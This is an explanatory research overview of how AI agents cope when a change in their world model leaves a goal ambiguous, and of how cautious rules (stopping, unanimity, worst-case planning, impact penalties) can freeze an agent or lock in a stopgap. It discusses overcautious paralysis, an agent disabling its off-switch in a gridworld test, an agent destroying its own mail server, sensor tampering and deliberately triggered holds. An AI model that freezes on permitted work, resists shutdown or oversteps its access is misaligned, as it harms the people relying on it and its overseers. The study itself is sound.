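# Paralysis and status-quo lock-in in AI systems that fall back on caution after their world model changes

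## When a world model changes and the goal no longer fits

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, an internal description it uses to predict the results of each action. Every world model divides the world into a set of things and categories, called its ontology. A delivery robot's ontology might contain streets, doors and parcels. People usually write an agent's goal in terms of its ontology. The goal "deliver the parcel" has a meaning because the robot's model includes parcels.

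Learning can change the categories in an agent's world model as well as its facts. In an ontology shift, a category that the goal mentions splits, merges with another or disappears, and the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. A common proposal is for the agent to act cautiously until the meaning is settled. But the agent may stop being useful, a temporary interpretation of its goal may become permanent, or someone may trigger the caution on purpose.

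### De Blanc's two ontologies

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave the first formal statement of the problem. An agent starts with an old ontology, O0, and its goal is a utility function U, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. The programmer defines U on the states of O0, U: O0 → ℝ, because those are the states the programmer understands. Later the agent comes to treat a new ontology, O1, as more accurate. It now predicts states of O1, but U is undefined on them, so the agent cannot calculate how good they are. This differs from giving every state a value of zero, which would make the agent indifferent between them. De Blanc concluded that the agent must resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

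De Blanc gives the example of an agent that starts with a classical model of physics and has to keep a region of space at a set temperature. In its old ontology, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum ontology may not refer to atoms at all. Programmers could avoid this problem by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders care about what the agent does to the world, and an agent with a goal about readings may tamper with them.

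The paper's own fix is a map φ from O1 back to O0. Each new state gets the utility of the old state it corresponds to, so the new utility function is U∘φ. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to each of several old states. To find φ, de Blanc searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. Translating a state from O1 into O0, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give close to what O1 predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for sensor readings as well as states.

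De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent models the corridor as four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers there are five. The best of ten search runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle ones. The goal carried over as hoped, with utility 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it becomes computationally intractable for large ontologies. The corridor is also an easy case because nearly everyone agrees on the right answer.

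### An invented example: the native trout

The following case is invented. A river authority gives an AI agent control of the reservoir gates and the movable barriers on a river, and tells it to "protect the native trout". The agent's model has one category for native trout and another for hatchery fish. Two years later a genetic survey shows that the native trout are three lineages, one of which lived in the river before the other two arrived, together with many hybrids. The instruction now has at least three candidate translations, meaning possible restatements of the old goal in the new categories:

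- T1: protect each of the three lineages.
- T2: protect the trout population as a whole, hybrids included.
- T3: protect only the original lineage.

Under T1, the agent should keep the barriers closed and share the cold water among the three tributaries where the lineages live. Under T2, it should open the barriers and let the fish reach whatever cold water there is. Under T3, it should send most of the water to one headwater stream. There is a drought, and fish die every month the agent delays.

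De Blanc's method would also give an answer here. It matches categories by how similar they are in the agent's predictions, and since lineages and hybrids swim, feed and die in much the same way, the result would probably be close to T2. But the river authority may care about separate lineages even if the distinction makes little difference to those predictions.

The LessWrong reference page *ontology identification* describes a similar case, in which an agent is built to make as much diamond as possible by programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. Once the agent learns nuclear physics, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The page compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and argues that redefining a category in terms of its parts can amount to deciding what is valuable in cases nobody had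 considered.

The same page predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, and that change alone could break the link to the goal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that deployment itself changes concepts, so that once AI systems produce misinformation, being helpful no longer means what it did before. Both arguments rest on imagined or general cases, and neither measures how often such shifts happen.

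### What researchers have proposed since

One approach is to find the old concept again in each new model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggested writing the goal as a specification that programmers can match to objects in whatever model the agent learns. *Ontology identification* extends the idea to a program that looks for diamond by its structure, or as the cause of pictures of diamonds, and reruns after every update. The page calls the translation step "utility rebinding" and reports no candidate formula for it.

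In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wanted to train a "reporter" that answers people's questions from the internal workings of a predictive machine-learning model. They wanted the reporter to translate, computing the answer to "where is the diamond?" from the model's own variables, such as what occupies each point in space. But training could instead produce a reporter that works out what a person watching a video of the scene would believe. If the people labelling the training examples make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on those examples, so the examples alone cannot ensure that training produces the translator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) leaves ontology mismatch out of its formal treatment and asks what would count as an honest answer about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

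*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves which concepts are guaranteed to translate between two models that make the same predictions about a shared set of observations. With the observations divided into parts, a concept in one model can always be recovered from the other if it meets two conditions: the parts are independent of each other once the concept is known, and each part alone is enough to determine the concept. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine it and the chunks are independent once it is known. No weaker conditions give the guarantee, and some sets of observations have no concept that meets them. After the survey, "native trout" seems unlikely to qualify, because samples from different tributaries may lead to different classifications of the fish.

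*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) makes the more practical suggestion that engineers who change a structure a value depends on should ship a map from the old structure to the new, as database engineers do when they change a schema. This helps when somebody knows the map, but in the trout case nobody does yet.

A more hopeful view is that capable models already have the concept that matters most. In *Dialogue*, a debate about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, one participant argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped what it means to be good, beyond mirroring human values. If so, people could leave more of the translating to the model. Understanding goodness would help less with the trout, because well-meaning biologists could defend any of the three translations.

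### Why hold at all

There is no agreed method for translating a goal into a new world model, so the agent can either guess at a translation or hold. A hold, or "holding pattern", is the cautious behaviour an agent keeps up while its goal is unsettled.

The main argument for holding is that some errors cannot be undone. If the agent guesses T2 and opens the barriers, the lineages interbreed, and after enough generations nobody can go back to T1. The agent may also be hard to redirect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that resetting an AI's goal can become too costly once the AI is expensive to replace, or practically impossible once it runs autonomously out of reach.

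*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent caught between obeying its owner and keeping another person's secret. The agent destroyed its own mail server, which the owner also needed, when it could have asked the other person to change a password. The case supports asking before acting, but it has no bearing on how to translate a goal into a new world model, because two values conflicted and the agent's categories hadn't changed.

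A rough calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the permanent loss from acting on a wrong guess, c the cost of a month's delay, and q the chance that m months of waiting bring the right answer. If the agent would otherwise fall back on its best guess at the end, holding pays when

p × q × L > m × c.

If nobody is going to answer, q is zero and no loss, however large, justifies the delay. But L and c both measure harm to the native trout, which depends on the translation. Opening the barriers is a disaster under T1 but may be a rescue under T2. So the agent sometimes has to settle part of the translation question before it can work out whether to wait for an answer.

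### The main holds

- Stop. The agent takes no further action on the unsettled goal and leaves the gates and barriers where they are.
- Ask a person. The agent explains the ambiguity to the river authority and waits for a choice between T1, T2 and T3.
- Keep the old reading. The agent goes on protecting every fish that it would have classed as native before the survey.
- Act only where all candidate translations agree. The agent carries out a plan if T1, T2 and T3 all count it as an improvement, and otherwise takes its default action, which is often to do nothing.
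- Plan for the worst candidate. The agent scores each plan by the translation that rates it lowest, then picks the plan whose lowest score is highest.
- Penalise large effects. The agent subtracts from each plan's score an amount that grows with how much the plan changes the river.

Agents can combine these, for example by asking a person and stopping until the reply comes. How often any plan passes the stricter tests depends on the payoffs, which are easy to see in a table of actions against translations.

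Asking the programmers sounds like the safest of the six options, and *ontology identification* favours it over optimising for a weighted mixture of the possible meanings. But the page points out that "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology, so a deep enough shift could leave the agent unsure whom to ask.

Keeping the old reading of the goal is not entirely neutral. In the trout example, it is close to choosing T2, because the old category included the hybrids. The diamond example is more extreme. If the agent's hypotheses allow only universes made of classical atoms, its simplest explanation for quantum experiments is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

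### The life of a hold, and where it fails

A hold begins when a test shows that the goal no longer has one clear meaning. Designers have to write that test before anyone knows how the world model will change. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows its beliefs may be incomplete. The agent can estimate how likely each action is to produce a surprise and what a change of world view would be worth on average, but it cannot predict which observation would cause that change.

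The agent is therefore prone to errors about when to enter a hold. In a false alarm, it enters a hold when it should have acted, for example because a contaminated sample suggests a fourth lineage that does not exist. People can also cause false alarms deliberately. An irrigation company that wants the water kept in the reservoir could send the agent doubtful genetic reports every spring. This would be an availability attack, which aims to stop a system from doing its legitimate work.

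During the hold, the agent either takes its default action or follows an interim interpretation of the goal until the question is settled. The danger is paralysis, where the agent stays so cautious that it is no longer useful. The gates do not move, the tributaries warm up, and the trout die under all three translations. Robotaxis fail in a similar way when they stop in the road and wait for remote staff.

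The release condition is the event or finding that ends the hold, such as a decision by the river authority. Designers can also set a time limit and an expiry action, which the agent takes if time runs out first. Lock-in happens when the hold fails to end. Suppose the agent protects all the trout alike as a stopgap. The authority builds its budget and fishing rules around that policy, the hybrids spread, and people stop discussing the question of lineages. Nobody has chosen T2, but choosing anything else gets harder each year.

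### Missing facts and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the evidence about cautious AI concerns two other situations, which are easy to confuse with an ontology shift.

One kind of uncertainty is about ordinary facts. The agent may not know how many trout live below a weir, but it could find out by counting them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives a human example, in which someone who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching matters and adds it to their routine. This changes how the person pursues the goal but not what the goal means.

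The other is an unfamiliar input. A river camera trained on footage from clear water has to classify fish in muddy floodwater. It may do so badly, but "native trout" still means the same thing, and an expert with a better view could correct each mistake.

A useful test is whether complete information would settle the matter. It would settle the cases of the count below the weir and the fish in the flood, but not the trout case, where the authority could sequence every fish in the river and still have to choose between T1, T2 and T3.

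De Blanc distinguished uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model, but the boundary between the two is not always sharp. He suggested that one might want to drop the distinction, give the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and have it generalise to the rest.

Economists and logicians who study unawareness, the lack of a concept, have proposed rules for how an agent should revise its beliefs when it gains the concept. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) sets out reverse Bayesianism, a rule Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. For any two events E and F that the agent could already describe, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same after the discovery: π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F). Learning about the lineages should not by itself make a wet autumn more likely relative to a dry one. *Dynamic Awareness*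 (2020) departs from that rule and lets a discovery increase uncertainty, because the agent may be unsure how to interpret the new propositions. These rules apply to beliefs and don't determine which of the newly distinguished fish the agent should value.

Nobody has documented a deployed AI system going through a full ontology shift, but some research systems handle part of the problem. The agent in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) can discover new variables, actions and factors that affect its reward. When it finds a new variable, it discards its old data but keeps the relative probabilities it had learned. *OPINE-World* (2026), built for the interactive games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, works out its own set of objects and types and keeps a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses. The reward in those games is unknown from the start, so there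 is no earlier goal to translate.

Evidence from robotaxis and language agents still applies to much of how a hold starts and continues. A vehicle that waits for an operator blocks the road whatever the reason for the wait, and an attacker may be able to trigger a stop without a change of ontology. The comparison is weakest for release, because an operator can usually look at the camera feed and tell the car what is in front of it, whereas the river authority has to decide what it wants.

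## How cautious decision rules lead to inaction

Three of the holds listed above are decision rules that an agent can compute: acting only where all candidate translations agree, planning for the worst candidate, and penalising large effects. Each can lead the agent to do nothing, and a table of payoffs shows when this happens.

Suppose that in the drought the river agent can release cold water from the reservoir, breed trout from mixed stock in a hatchery, or remove the barrier between the lineages. The invented numbers below are the gains from each action compared with leaving the river alone.

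| Action | T1: each lineage | T2: whole population | T3: original lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release water | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| Hatchery breeding from mixed stock | −5 | +8 | +3 |
| Remove the barrier | −8 | +9 | −2 |
| Leave the river alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hatchery adds fish but blurs the lineages, and removing the barrier blurs them faster. Releasing water helps under every translation, but only a little under T3, because most of the water goes to tributaries where the original lineage doesn't live.

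### Unanimity with a default

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) proposed a theory of choice for people who cannot put a single probability on each event. The standard theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. Bewley replaced that assumption with inertia, the assumption that a person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative to it.

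Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, give the preference as a formula. The person holds a set Π of probability distributions over the possible states of the world, s. Option x is at least as good as option y when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set:

x ≿ y if and only if Σ π(s)u(x(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)u(y(s)) for every π in Π.

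The larger the set, the more pairs of options the person cannot rank.

Bewley's candidates are beliefs about the world, whereas the river agent's candidates differ in what they value. The same test still works. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes a unanimity principle for groups, by which society should prefer one option to another if every member does. If each translation counts as a member, and Gᵢ(a) is the gain from action a over the default under translation Tᵢ, the agent's rule is:

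take action a only if Gᵢ(a) > 0 for every i.

Only the water release passes. T1 blocks the hatchery, and both T1 and T3 block removing the barrier.

Inertia causes the inaction here more than the disagreement does. Lopomo and colleagues distinguish a maximal option, which no other option beats, from an optimal one, which is at least as good as all the others. Releasing water, hatchery breeding and removing the barrier are all maximal, because each scores higher than either of the others under at least one translation, but none is optimal. An agent allowed to take any maximal action could do any of the three, including removing the barrier, but it could not leave the river alone, because releasing water is better under all three translations. Inertia takes away that freedom by giving one option a special status.

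Now suppose the agent thinks of a fourth translation, T4: protect the trout as a wild population that can survive without help from the dam. It gives T4 a weight of 1% and each of the others 33%. Under T4, the water release has a gain of −1, because it makes the fish more dependent on the reservoir. The expected gain from the release barely changes:

0.33 × (4 + 6 + 1) − 0.01 × 1 = 3.62.

But the release no longer passes the unanimity rule, and neither does anything else. The rule ignores how likely the agent considers each translation, so a very unlikely one can block an action just as the agent's best guess can.

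A milder version of the rule takes weights into account. Lopomo and colleagues work with a kind of set called ε-contamination, which starts from a best estimate π and mixes in a share ε of any other distribution π′, giving (1 − ε)π + επ′. If the agent treats its weights on the translations this way, an action passes when

(1 − ε) × average gain + ε × lowest gain > 0.

The release then passes for any ε below about 0.78, despite T4. But riskier actions pass too. With only the original three translations at equal weight, the hatchery passes for any ε below about 0.29, although it is a serious loss under T1. At ε = 1, any one translation is again enough to block an action.

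Designers could also make the test stricter. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) considers inertia in a model where people approximate complicated options with simpler ones, then compare an upper estimate of the default with a lower estimate of the alternative. An alternative can fail this comparison even if it is better than the default in every case, because the default's best case may be better than the alternative's worst.

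### How the number of candidates matters

Suppose that an action has a 0.8 probability of beating the default under each candidate meaning of the agent's goal, and that the candidates are independent. With k candidates, the action beats the default under all of them, and so passes, with probability 0.8^k. That is 51% for three candidates, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty. An agent that tries to be thorough by listing every meaning its goal might have therefore becomes less likely to act.

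This overstates the problem, because candidates are usually correlated. Lineages have value under both T1 and T3, for example, and removing the barrier is a loss under both. If twenty candidates fall into three families whose members always agree, the chance of passing goes back up to 51%.

The agent also has more than one action to try. With ten candidates and ten independent actions, the chance that at least one action passes is

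1 − (1 − 0.8^10)^10 ≈ 68%.

With twenty candidates, ten actions give only an 11% chance that at least one passes, and the agent would need about sixty for an even chance. Actions are also correlated. Ten schedules for releasing the same water would mostly pass or fail together, so a long list of options may contain only a few real alternatives. An action may also pass because its effects are too small to fail under any candidate, in which case the agent acts but is not much more useful than if it had done nothing.

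So requiring unanimity does not always lead to paralysis, but paralysis becomes likely when the candidates disagree for unrelated reasons and the agent has few different actions to choose from.

### Worst-case planning

The unanimity rule leaves many pairs of options unranked. Worst-case planning ranks every pair by comparing the two options' lowest scores. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats worst-case planning as a way of completing the unanimity rule, since the two agree on every pair that the unanimity rule ranks.

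Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used worst-case planning in a robot that doubts its own reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. A designer, Alice, writes the function with certain surroundings in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence of what she wants. The method has four steps:

1. The reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) records features of the path, such as how much grass it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight.
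2. The robot assumes that Alice chose her written weights w̃ because they lead to good behaviour in the training world M̃, as judged by her true weights w*. In symbols, P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w*·φ(ξ)]). The expectation is over the paths a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β stands for how good Alice is at writing reward functions.
3. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, meaning a probability for each possible set of true weights given what Alice wrote: P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*).
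4. The robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

The team tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld (a small simulated map of squares). Alice wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so she doesn't think to mention lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior remains very uncertain about that weight. The test map is 5% lava. A robot that takes Alice's reward function literally may drive through the lava, while one that plans for the worst case goes around it.

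The test had four versions. In two of them, the robot had direct indicators of terrain type, and in one of these the lava looked like the target to one of its two sensors. In the third, the robot worked from raw 50-dimensional observations, and in the fourth, from the output of a classifier that had never seen lava. The team measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. Worst-case planning lowered that share when the robot had direct indicators, and did about as well with raw observations. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target.

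The measure did not count whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defers to a human mentor.

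Lavaland is closer to an ontology shift than most experiments are, because lava is a category missing from the original goal. But Alice, unlike the river authority, already knows what she wants and could say so immediately.

#### The reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix that whether a worst-case planner freezes depends on what it measures rewards against. If the scale is shifted so that the second of two actions always scores zero, the planner follows the unanimity rule with the second action as the default. It chooses that action unless the first scores higher under every set of weights in the sample.

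The trout table works the same way, because it measures everything against leaving the river alone. With T4 included, the water release has a worst score of −1 and doing nothing has a worst score of 0, so the agent does nothing. But suppose it scores the state of the river itself, in a drought that is bad under every translation:

| Action | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
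| Leave the river alone | −6 | −7 | −3 | −2 | −7 |
| Release water | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

The gains from the release are still +4, +6, +1 and −1. But the planner now releases the water, because the worst score if it does is −3, compared with −7 if it doesn't.

This depends on where the zero falls on each translation's scale. If every T4 score were ten points lower, leaving the river alone would still score exactly one point higher than the release under T4. But the worst scores would become −12 for doing nothing and −13 for the release, so the planner would do nothing, even though neither the river nor anyone's preferences had changed. To use scores like these, designers have to decide how a bad outcome under one translation compares with a bad outcome under another.

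Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points against which a robot can measure rewards. If the robot uses its initial state, it tries to stay there when the rewards are very uncertain. If it uses the average features of its behaviour in training, it falls back on paths like those it took in training. With the third option, it compares each path with the other available paths. The training reference worked best in an initial comparison, which the team attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. An agent that has been through an ontology shift may not be able to use this reference, because its old features may no longer describe anything in its new model.

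#### Staying near the start

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, studied how much reward a cautious planner gives up while it is still learning what people want. The agent moved around 12-by-12 gridworlds and asked which of several reward functions led to the best behaviour. As it learned, it planned either for the worst reward in a sample or for the average reward minus a penalty for the variance of the possible rewards.

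In the paths Liampas shows, two cautious planners tended to stay close to the start. One used the worst of 100 sampled rewards, and the other multiplied the variance by 100. While the agent was unsure of the reward function, even the best-performing cautious setting, which multiplied the variance by 1, earned much less than a planner that ignored risk. The gap shrank abruptly once the agent was almost certain. Liampas calls the general problem "blindness to success", in which the agent gives certainty so much weight that it may ignore its goal and remain in states it considers safe.

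This suggests that paralysis can be temporary if the agent gets good answers. In the basic set-up, the agent identified the reward function exactly after asking six questions, each answered in five different gridworlds. But the answers came from a program that knew the true reward function. Liampas points out that a person would not know it and would have trouble judging reward functions from their weights. After an ontology shift, the questions may have no settled answers.

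A variance penalty can also make an agent reject an action that does good under every translation. With equal weights on T1, T2 and T3, the water release has an average gain of 3.67 and a variance of 4.22. If the penalty is 1 times the variance, the release scores −0.56, so the agent leaves the river alone. The score is negative only because the size of the gain differs between translations.

A variance penalty does not always favour inaction. Liampas describes an extreme case in which an agent chooses a harmful action because it is certain of that action's reward but uncertain about the reward of every intended action. Such an agent is safe only if at least one of the options it is certain about is harmless.

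### Penalties for large effects

With an impact penalty, the agent instead pursues its goal as written but is penalized for changing the world too much. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a version called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and discourages actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. The idea is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

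Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the most reward the agent could expect towards auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

The agent then maximises R(s,a) − λ × PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s), where R is the reward for its main goal, λ is the weight on the penalty, and SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s,∅). Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

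In five small gridworlds, an agent with this penalty and λ = 0.67 achieved the best possible outcome every time, while an ordinary agent did so in two. For example, the cautious agent reached its goal without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. So an agent with an impact penalty can still be useful.

Above λ = 1, however, the agent never reaches its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent cannot earn anything towards its auxiliary goals, so every Qᵢ(s,a) is zero. The penalty therefore equals SCALE(s), and their ratio is 1. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the agent gets 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues found that two simpler variants of their agent left an off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, a setting that would also have stopped those variants from finishing their tasks.

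Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the method and prove a more general result. Their penalty, Δ(s,a), adds up how far each of several overseers scores an action from a cautious default, a₀. An overseer can be anything that produces a score, such as a smaller AI model. The agent maximises U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a), where U is its own estimate of how good the action is. If the numbers of situations and actions are finite, and every action other than the default has some penalty, then there is a finite weight above which the agent always takes the default. In a given situation s, the threshold is the largest value of

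[U(s,a) − U(s,a₀)] / Δ(s,a)

over the other actions, or zero if all those values are negative. The largest threshold across all situations is enough to stop the agent everywhere.

In the trout example, let T1, T2 and T3 be the overseers, and let the agent's own score be the average gain. The water release has an average gain of 3.67 and a penalty of 4 + 6 + 1 = 11, so the agent stops releasing water once λ reaches 3.67/11, or one third. Making the release ten times more beneficial would not change this threshold, because the penalty would also be ten times larger. A λ of one third here rules out every action, including those that all three translations favour.

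This happens because the penalty counts improvements as changes. If it counted only losses, the water release would have no penalty under the three translations, and no value of λ would rule it out. But Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue its auxiliary goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In their off-switch test, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern with one of their baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and noted that penalising all differences can hinder desirable changes.

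#### Choosing the weight

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld. They kept the weight that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, which the agent could not see. Both methods need somebody who can recognise good behaviour. In the trout case, people who favour T1 would disagree with people who favour T2 about whether removing the barrier showed that λ was too low.

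Overman and Bayati adjust the weight λ while the agent is running. After each step, they add η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the loss the agent has just caused, α is the average loss people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to reverse the increase. If the default is harmless, a frozen agent will eventually start acting again.

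One test of an adjustable penalty for unethical choices used text adventure games in which people had labelled those choices. In one game, an agent that always took the most cautious choice earned an average reward of 35, compared with 54 for an agent with no penalty. With a target of 15% violations, an agent with the adjustable penalty earned 55.5, and the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%. With a target of 5%, it earned 39.5. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the cautious choice was the one with the fewest violations. They also come with an agreed list of what counts as a violation, which an agent with an unsettled goal would not have.

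### The default also has effects

All three rules treat staying with the default as safe. In the drought, the default is harmful under every translation, but the payoff table doesn't show this because it measures payoffs relative to the default. The default therefore scores zero in every column, even if it is getting worse every week.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If a penalty compares each action with doing nothing, the agent receives no penalty for crashing, or for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. They suggest using "follow the road" as the default instead, but say that such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task.

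Even the meaning of "doing nothing" is open to choice. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, the states against which a penalty measures change:

- The starting state. The agent tries to keep the world as it first found it. In a gridworld with a sushi conveyor belt, agents with two of the three penalties took the dish off the belt to stop a person from eating it.
- The world as it would be if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke as it would have without them.
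- The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This avoided both problems but is the version that fails on the winding road.

An agent managing a river with the first baseline might resist natural changes in the trout population. With the second, it might cool a stream and then let it warm up again. With the third, it would treat deaths from the drought as part of the background.

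A harmful default also breaks the mechanism meant to end the caution. Overman and Bayati assume that the default causes no loss, and they list this requirement as a limitation. Suppose the river agent counts dead trout as losses, and more die each month than the target allows. Once the agent freezes, each month of deaths raises λ, which makes the agent more cautious, so it keeps the gates shut and never starts again.

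A related weakness of the unanimity rule is that it favors whatever is already happening. Suppose the hatchery had been running before the genetic survey. Closing it would now bring gains of +5, −8 and −3 under T1, T2 and T3, and replacing it with a water release would bring +9, −2 and −2. Neither change passes the rule, so the agent would keep breeding mixed stock, even though the same rule would have stopped it from opening the hatchery.

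Inaction can also build up from small decisions. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot with two nearly equal routes and a small penalty for setting off. Each time it replans, waiting one more moment scores slightly better than committing to a route, so it keeps planning and never moves. Strict safety margins can also keep it still by ruling out the first step of both routes. Howard's robot is a constructed example on a small grid, and its goal is clear. But an agent in a hold could make the same mistake if each week it compared only that week's dead fish with the downside of moving the gates. The calculation in the previous section avoids this by counting the losses over the whole wait.

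### Would a confused agent freeze anyway?

The agent described so far has a default and a rule for when to leave it. In 2011, people on the forum LessWrong argued about whether an agent with neither would also stop once its goal had lost its meaning, because it would have nothing left to pursue.

The argument began with an informal typology of ontology crises that Stuart Armstrong posted that October. Armstrong thought it very unlikely that an AI would find the world completely incomprehensible, since its own observations and deductions would probably have caused the crisis. In a second case, the AI would still understand the world, but its utility function would be so scrambled that nothing it did could affect the result. For example, the function might give wildly different values to states of a chaotic system that the AI could not control. Armstrong expected such an AI to become "catatonic"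 and rated the danger as low. He rated the danger as very high if the AI could still influence its scrambled utility, because it would probably still seek power.

One commenter thought catatonia extremely unlikely. They argued that an agent that could hardly affect its utility might gather resources to find out whether it could affect it more, or act for the sake of improbable worlds where its actions mattered. Armstrong replied that the case was about values that are impossible to influence, and that an action that helps in one improbable world would do harm in another. A second commenter answered that nothing is impossible from the agent's point of view, because its hardware might be faulty and it could investigate that.

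Another commenter objected that the prediction relied on picturing the AI as a confused person spinning round and falling over. They argued that the software's behaviour would be undefined and would depend on how the programmers had built the system. Parts of the AI might carry on working without a meaningful overall goal. For instance, a memory manager that plans ahead within its own small task could end up directing the whole system. The AI would shut down quietly only if its designers had specified that it should do so when its preferences stopped making sense.

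Armstrong's reply is sound for the narrow case in the typology. If no action can change the expected utility, the agent has no reason to prefer acting. But it has no reason to prefer staying still either, so what it does depends on how the program breaks ties. When utilities are undefined, as in de Blanc's case, the agent's behavior depends on what value the program substitutes for them.

Lavaland offers a small piece of evidence that an agent won't necessarily stop when its goal becomes unclear. The literal robot had no meaningful reward for lava, but when it had to work from observations or a classifier, its reward function still gave each lava square an arbitrary number. The robot acted on these numbers and sometimes drove into the lava. The robot that avoided lava did so because its designers had given it a posterior over rewards and a worst-case planner. Designers who want an agent to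 stop in that situation have to build in a way to detect the problem and a safe way to stop, and both must keep working when the goal fails.

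## Waiting for human guidance that comes late or not at all

An agent that cannot find a safe enough action could ask a person what to do. In theory this ends the paralysis, because a cautious agent can learn from the answers and gradually stop needing to ask. But the proofs of this assume that the person replies immediately. In practice, many agents may ask the same few people at the same time, and each agent has to do something while it waits.

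### The case for asking

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate the need for help. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing it has observed indicates which is which, and it can't undo its choice. No learning method can guarantee a good result without help, but a mentor who knows the right action can solve the problem with one answer.

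Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Some of its standards measure only how well an agent acts from the state it has already reached. By such a standard, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state is successful, because no other available action would do better.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case and has a precise rule for when to ask. The agent holds many world-models, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. At each step it does the following:

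1. It takes its most probable world-models, one after another, until together they hold more than a share β of the total probability.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Call that lowest reward Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities. It then calculates X, the expected reward from acting as that mentor would in that world.
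4. It draws a random positive number Z, and lets the mentor choose the action if X > Y + Z. It also does this whenever Y = 0.

Rewards here range from 0 to 1. Suppose Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If X is 0.7 and Y is 0.4, the agent defers to the mentor with a probability of 15%. When the gap between X and Y shrinks to 0.02, the probability falls to 1%.

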